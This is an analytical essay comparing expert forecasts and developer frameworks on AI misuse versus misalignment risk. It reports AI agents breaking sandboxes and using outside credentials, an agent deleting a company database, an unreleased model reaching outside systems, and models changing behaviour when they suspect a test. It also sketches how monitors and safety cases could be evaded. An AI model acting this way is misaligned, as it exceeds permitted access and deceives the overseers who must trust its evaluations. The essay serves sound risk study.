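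The experts also differed on what counts as an AI pursuing its own goals. One included a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working on an assigned task. Another thought that many limited systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, were more likely than a single superintelligence. A third doubted that any AI was advanced enough to create its own goals. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of Carlsmith's scenario, in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity.

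### What the comparison cannot bear

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so different groups produced the two main figures. Eighty-four considered themselves experts on weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 on AI with its own goals. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others do, so a difference of four percentage points could easily come from who answered.

The top level of harm also has no upper limit. Suppose a typical catastrophe from weapons would kill two million people, and a typical catastrophe from misalignment would kill all eight billion. A 21% chance of the first is an expected loss of 420,000 lives, and a 17% chance of the second is an expected loss of 1.36 billion. The expected loss from misalignment would be more than 3,000 times as large, despite its lower probability.

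Losses above $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, and the scale does not require a single event to cause the whole loss. Saeri and colleagues had planned a threshold of $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. It is easy to imagine cyberattacks causing losses on this scale, which may have increased the estimate for misuse. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also gives the collapse of democratic norms or privacy as an example of catastrophic harm.

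Deaths alone probably don't explain the MIT experts' 21% estimate. In the biosecurity surveys discussed earlier, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% to 1.5%, depending on AI's abilities. Even the higher figure comes to only about 7% over five years. The MIT experts must have been more pessimistic, or also been considering other weapons or large financial and political damage.

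The MIT experts' estimates seem high in general. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. But even with precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance. Some experts may have been reluctant to assign almost no probability to the most severe level.

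The sample may also have contributed to this. The researchers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' recommendations, and 20% of them took part. Others volunteered. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than experts who ignore it.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel more precise questions about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the May and June 2026 survey that produced the cybercrime forecasts, the institute also asked about two much larger kinds of harm.

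The less extreme was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 16% chance of such an event by that year.

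The institute's figure is hard to reconcile with the MIT survey. An event that kills 50 people is much more likely than one that kills a million, and the institute's question covered every way AI might cause the smaller event. Its figure should therefore be well above the MIT estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, but it is lower. The MIT experts could count political harm and perhaps losses that built up over time, and Saeri and colleagues averaged their answers instead of taking the median. These differences might explain much of the gap, so quoting either figure without the question behind it could mislead readers.

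Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They ranked transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. An error in a power station's control system could kill 50 people without anyone misusing AI or the AI having any aim of its own, so part of the 62% fits neither picture of AI risk.

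The more extreme event was an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The experts made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

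Each of these forecasts assumes that one of the scenarios is true. A forecaster who held the median views and gave each scenario a 50% chance of being true would put the overall chance by 2100 at 6%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed 800 million people.

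Evidence from earlier in 2026 makes the slow scenario look less likely. In April and May, the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast as 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

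If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. By that reasoning, a nuclear war that began with an AI-assisted cyberattack could count as an AI catastrophe. The forecasts don't distinguish between misuse and misalignment, so they can't show which would kill more people.

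The panel separately forecast the loss of political freedom, which death counts do not measure. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

The medians also don't show how much the estimates vary. Across all the panel's forecasts, about half of the variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

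### Earlier forecasts and the views of AI safety leaders

The institute's first large study of these questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month contest in 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had an incentive to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

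In their final 2022 forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Their estimates for human extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38%. The experts' 12% is slightly higher than the institute's current panel forecasts even if AI progresses rapidly, so these surveys don't show that experts have become more worried since 2022. However, the two expert groups had different members, and the 2022 forecasts did not assume any particular rate of progress.

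Estimates varied enormously within each group. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The wording of the question also strongly affected the answers, at least among the public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but less than one in ten million when a different group answered with odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

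The institute then studied why people disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about the risk and 11 concerned about it in the spring of 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were experts. After eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

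For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. Permanent rule by AI over a large and prosperous population would not count.

Leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk give some of the highest figures. In February 2026, attendees of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the range 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One thought extinction itself was less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and didn't think disempowerment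 would necessarily make the future bad.

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. They may have thought that too few people were working on human takeover, rather than that it was more likely. Memos arguing for this change had also circulated among the attendees and may have influenced some of them.

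The table puts the main estimates side by side. The MIT figures are means and the others are medians.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Threshold | By | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, 84 experts, 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.0% |
| MIT survey, 125 experts, 2025 | AI pursuing its own goals | Same | 2030 | About 17% |
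| MIT survey, 120 experts, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities | Same | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | Any AI-driven event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Institute's panel, experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Same | Same | Same | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
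| XPT, 2022 | AI catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| XPT, 2022 | Extinction from AI | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 22 people, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Summit attendees, 59 people, 2026 | Existential risk from any cause | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

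### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Experts may disagree partly because they imagine advanced AI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.) Field asked them how much they agreed with nine statements and looked for opinions that tended to go together.

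People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Others, who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

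Many people held some opinions from each camp. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, since someone can think that a 20% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is far too high and still consider a 1% chance a good reason for concern.

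Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this.) The survey also asked about *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

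People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety, and some make it their career, so these differences don't show that learning about safety makes people more worried. The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

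Field tried to change people's opinions in an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts had a clear effect. But people learn much less from a few minutes of reading than from studying a subject, so this result doesn't rule out Field's explanation.

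The sample limits what the survey can show about experts in general. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and only 87 reached the final part. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Safety researchers were 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field did the study. A few people with both strong opinions and specialist knowledge could have produced much of the link between opinions and knowledge.

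### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues' project is a stronger test of whether sceptics simply don't know the arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and each side learned to summarise the other's case well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate only rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The project had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. But it is good evidence that the two sides weren't just misunderstanding each other.

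Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Similarly, the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises thought the early ones were likely and the final ones very unlikely.

A large part of the disagreement was about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Their estimates of the probability of a bad outcome were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing. Questions that stop at 2100 therefore cover most of what the concerned group feared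 but leave out most of what the sceptics feared.

The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI. RAND's later study partly supports that view, although an AI could end human control without killing everyone.

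The makeup of the two groups may also have contributed to the gap in the 2022 tournament. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Those experts may have attended because they understood the danger, or their social circle may have made it seem more likely. Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on questions with answers that are known within a few years, so their records don't show how accurately they can estimate a 0.1% chance of something happening by 2100.

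### What would have narrowed the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. The best question they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

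Two participants' forecasts show why the effect would be so small. The sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found that AI had these abilities, the concerned participant would raise their estimate to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly change theirs, so they would disagree more. If METR didn't find this by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would lower their estimate to 19.4%. Most of the agreement the researchers expected would therefore come from these abilities not appearing by then.

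Other sceptics would respond more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, and to 1.3% if AI systems killed people in two incidents, with more deaths in the second. The concerned group's estimates depended more on progress in alignment. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics' estimates wouldn't change. Economic growth and many of the usual measures of AI progress made little difference to either group's estimates.

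The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to METR's question but doesn't settle it, because the agents didn't show that they could keep running when people tried to stop them.

By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had similar views about how quickly AI would advance and how important it would be. In 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be the technology of the decade by 2040, but by 2026 they most often expected it to be the technology of the century, as electricity was. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute defined artificial general intelligence roughly as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

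That agreement might not extend to the worst outcomes. The sceptics and concerned participants in 2023 already agreed that very powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

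## How developers and governments rate the two risks

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before forecasters could settle their disagreements, so most avoid estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Instead, a company names an ability that would make a catastrophe easier to cause, called a *capability threshold*, and tests each new model for it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, or sometimes before developing it further.

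For example, the threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. If novices succeed much more often with the model than without it, the company has to filter questions about pathogens and protect the model from theft. This test measures only the uplift term in the misuse formula. The method's main attraction is that the company can test its own model without knowing how many people want to start an epidemic, a number it can't count.

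The method works less well for misalignment. A company can test whether a model is able to evade its monitors, but the danger also depends on whether the model would try to.

### The frameworks of three companies

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, paired capability levels with safeguards, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that general commitment. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the first assessment under the new version, Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on regular reports about overall risk. The model in that assessment scored near the maximum on many of the tests, so Anthropic had to rely on judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy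 Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. The company won't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

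The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. The table compares the three approaches, using the 2025 texts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) or with new ones (CB-2) | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
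| **A system acting on its own** | Some ability to act autonomously and deceive, in a system with wide access that people rely on heavily | Under study, with no threshold yet | Enough awareness and stealth to undermine human control |
| **Automated AI research** | A sustained doubling of the pace of development | From a capable research assistant (High) to full automation (Critical) | Much faster AI progress, or automation of a whole research team |
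| **Main evidence** | Exercises with experts, audits of behaviour, measures of research speed | Automated tests, followed by closer study | Early-warning tests |
| **Who decides** | Company leaders | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal councils |

In each case, the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to use or sell it. But at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, according to the company's record of changes to the policy.

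Anthropic's threshold for a system acting on its own concerns actions leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", as quoted in the notes *Autonomy Threat Models*. The threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how people use the system. A model could cross it without becoming more capable if staff came to depend on it and gave it access to more of the company's systems.

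The thresholds for automated research are relevant to both risks. Faster research could lead to better weapons and more capable agents, and leave less time to prepare for either.

### Why Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2 "low" for misalignment

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's misalignment as low. To reach this rating, the company started from the argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and considered what the new model changed.

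In that argument, Anthropic sorts possible failures by whether anyone knows about them and how widely they affect the model's behaviour. For each kind, it judges how much harm to expect and whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
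| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The safeguards are weakest against the last kind, so the "low" rating depends heavily on Anthropic being right that this kind is very unlikely to exist. Four arguments support that judgment. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models each suggest that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

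Several moderately reassuring findings can together support a strong conclusion only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each reassuring finding is three times as likely from a safe model as from a misaligned one. One finding lowers the chance to 7.7%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 2.7%. If a misaligned model could produce both findings by recognising that it was being tested, the second would leave the chance near 7.7%. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

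The rating had been "very low" until the summer. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

Mythos 5.2 behaved better than the model behind the worst of those incidents. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The August report had also rated Mythos 5 "low", the same rating as Mythos 5.2, even though Mythos 5 misbehaved more than twelve times as often in this test.

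The improvement is also hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 is more aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found that suspicion of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company measured how often this happens but did little to estimate how it changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is unclear how far the 3.1% figure can be trusted.

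In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the misalignment argument using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check whether the underlying evidence is right.

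### How the misuse assessment differs

To assess misuse risk, Anthropic asks what people could do with a model and whether they can access that ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a biological exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 to work on hard research problems, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

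These figures suggest that the model saves a lot of time, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for helping to create new weapons. No team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited loosely relevant research and overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but complains that Anthropic hasn't specified what result would have crossed the threshold.

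The reassuring evidence here is that the model does part of the job badly, which will stop being true as models improve. The argument that misalignment risk is low relies more on the model behaving well. A more capable model might continue to behave well, or might only appear to.

The safeguards against the two risks also differ. Anthropic sells one model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. These restrictions mean fewer people can misuse the model's full abilities, but they don't change any aims the model might have, because both forms are the same model.

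Keeping a model inside the company also affects the two risks unevenly. In August, Anthropic had a stronger system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding it prevents outside customers from misusing it. But Anthropic considers catastrophic misalignment more likely to arise from use inside the company than from use by customers, so withholding a model leaves most of that risk in place.

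The main ratings in Anthropic's report cover four threats: misalignment, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. They leave out cyberattacks by customers. The company tests cyber ability separately, and Mythos 5.2 does very well. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards.

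Pogorelec also reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That could well be true if the old filters mostly stopped harmless requests, but the number of blocked requests would also fall if the new filters were missing more attacks.

### A threshold with a disputed result

The sharpest disagreement over Mythos 5.2 concerned automated research. Anthropic's threshold is crossed when AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show such a doubling. In November, Anthropic again decided that its model hadn't crossed the threshold.

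Days before the November release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, which is below the threshold, but possibly by as much as 3, which is well above it. Mowshowitz, who reports these figures, rejects Anthropic's decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

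METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 itself and concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was not certain. So a model can plausibly cross a threshold without being close to the outcome it is meant to prevent. An early warning should work this way, but it helps only if the company treats an uncertain result near the threshold as a warning.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It also introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

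Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run experiments on its research computers. In its safety case, the company might claim that the agent can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice an attempt to break out, and that staff could stop the agent before it did serious damage. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, security specialists might spend a week trying to break out of the same computers. A reviewer who doubts the monitor can challenge that claim without arguing about AI risk in general.

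A threshold makes safeguards compulsory once a model has a given ability, while a safety case has to show that the safeguards work. Safety cases suit misalignment because no single test can rule it in or out. Anthropic's August argument has the same form. A forerunner was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, including Holden Karnofsky, who made the 2012 proposal for tools. The report concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

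A safety case is only as reliable as its least reliable claim. In all four break-ins involving Claude, the company's instructions to the model were based on the false assumption that it had no internet access. Writing the assumption down as a claim would have given someone the job of checking it, but wouldn't have made it true. A safety case can also omit a danger that nobody thought of. Anthropic's argument includes a separate claim that it has considered enough possible dangers, which is probably the hardest claim to test.

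### What governments have adopted

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence that Yoshua Bengio chairs, groups risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It places loss of control under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability, because nobody intends it.

Bengio and colleagues are more certain about malicious use than about loss of control. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and attackers use it in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. Those results are a reason for precaution but don't prove that the models are dangerous. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about the likelihood, and they judge that the systems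 of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving. Their review came out in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident is stronger evidence of ability than they had, but the agents lost their access within days, so it doesn't overturn the review's conclusion.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four systemic risks that companies must always assess:

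- help with CBRN weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The first two are mainly misuse, and the last is closest to misalignment. Manipulation could be either, depending on whether the aim comes from a person or the model. "Systemic" has a wider meaning here than in the international review, where it refers only to effects on society as a whole.

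These rules have already changed what companies cover. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no threshold for loss of control. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian requirements. The new framework covers all four of the code's risks, according to Aesop Academy (2026). It also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, if they might get around oversight. But OpenAI (2026) still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach.

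### Severity beyond the threshold

Two OpenAI frameworks count harm as catastrophic at levels far below the million deaths in the MIT survey. Its framework for regulators uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Its Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

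A low threshold makes sense for a law, because governments want to prevent disasters that kill a hundred people. But like the open-ended top level of harm in the MIT survey, it can't be used to rank the disasters above it. A model that could kill 60 people and one that could kill six million both exceed the threshold of 50. Separate levels such as CB-1 and CB-2 help a little with weapons, but Anthropic's misalignment threshold has no higher level to separate a model that could cause one global disaster from one that could permanently end human control.

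### The probability that remains after safeguards

Thresholds do not quantify the risk that remains after a company adds the required safeguards. "Sufficiently minimized" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The remaining risk also depends on whether the safeguards work as the company believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, and it therefore revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

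As an invented example, suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 3% without filters and 0.3% with them. If such a gap made the filters fail completely for eleven months of the year, the chance would be about 2.8%. A partial failure would raise the chance less, but in either case the company would have believed the chance was 0.3%.

The total risk is also hard to judge from ratings of single models. Twenty "low-risk" models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, would together have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one.

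## When a small or uncertain probability justifies action

Suppose a government can afford one large programme, either to prevent AI-assisted attacks or to keep AI systems under human control. It could compare the expected losses. In this invented example, misuse has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people, an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. A takeover by misaligned AI would kill all eight billion people, so it has the same expected loss if its yearly probability is one in 800,000. Misalignment is the larger risk only if its true probability is higher than that.

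Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 40 times the break-even figure, but the lowest estimates were far below that figure. Forecasters with much the same information would therefore rank the two risks in opposite orders.

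The result also depends on the worst cases of misuse. If one in 8,000 of the attacks in this example killed everyone instead of a million people, the expected loss from misuse would double.

### Pascal's mugging

Comparing expected losses can lead to absurd decisions if a large enough harm can make up for any probability, however small. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a huge number of people. The number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe, but a few symbols are enough to define it.

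Yudkowsky was considering an AI that, like Bengio's Scientist AI, assigns lower prior probabilities to theories with longer descriptions. But adding a few bits to a description can multiply the number of victims enormously. The harm grows much faster than the probability shrinks, so the AI would pay. He had no satisfactory solution, but he would sooner have doubted his understanding of rationality than handed over the money.

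In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at only one in 10 quadrillion, but that still gives him an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

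Pascal loses his wallet because he puts no limit on the value of extra happy days and doesn't lower the probability as the promise grows. He handles an ordinary offer more sensibly earlier in the dialogue, giving the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much money. Someone who always lowered the probability at least as fast as the promise grew would keep the wallet.

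The argument for reducing AI risk doesn't need unlimited stakes. If only people alive today count, the worst outcome is eight billion deaths, and a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of that is an expected loss of less than a millionth of a life. But if everyone who might ever live also counts, the stakes can be so large that even a chance that small can seem to justify action. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates this problem with a stranger in a pub who tries to get a free pint by appealing to the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future.

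In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base their policies on the value of future generations, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### How small is too small?

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely guard against risks of about one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because of engine failure. Airliners can still fly on their remaining engine, and pilots practise for engine failure even though most will never experience it. Nobody regards this training as a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers also search for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation,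 although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

Lewis suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which a probability is too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging. The break-even figure of one in 800,000 is just above it. But the size of a risk depends on whether it is measured for a single act or year, or over a longer period. By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million. Anyone who ignored risks that small would never look, and crossing that way once a day for 70 years would carry about an 18% chance of injury. Similarly, a yearly risk of one in 800,000 becomes about one in 8,000 over a century.

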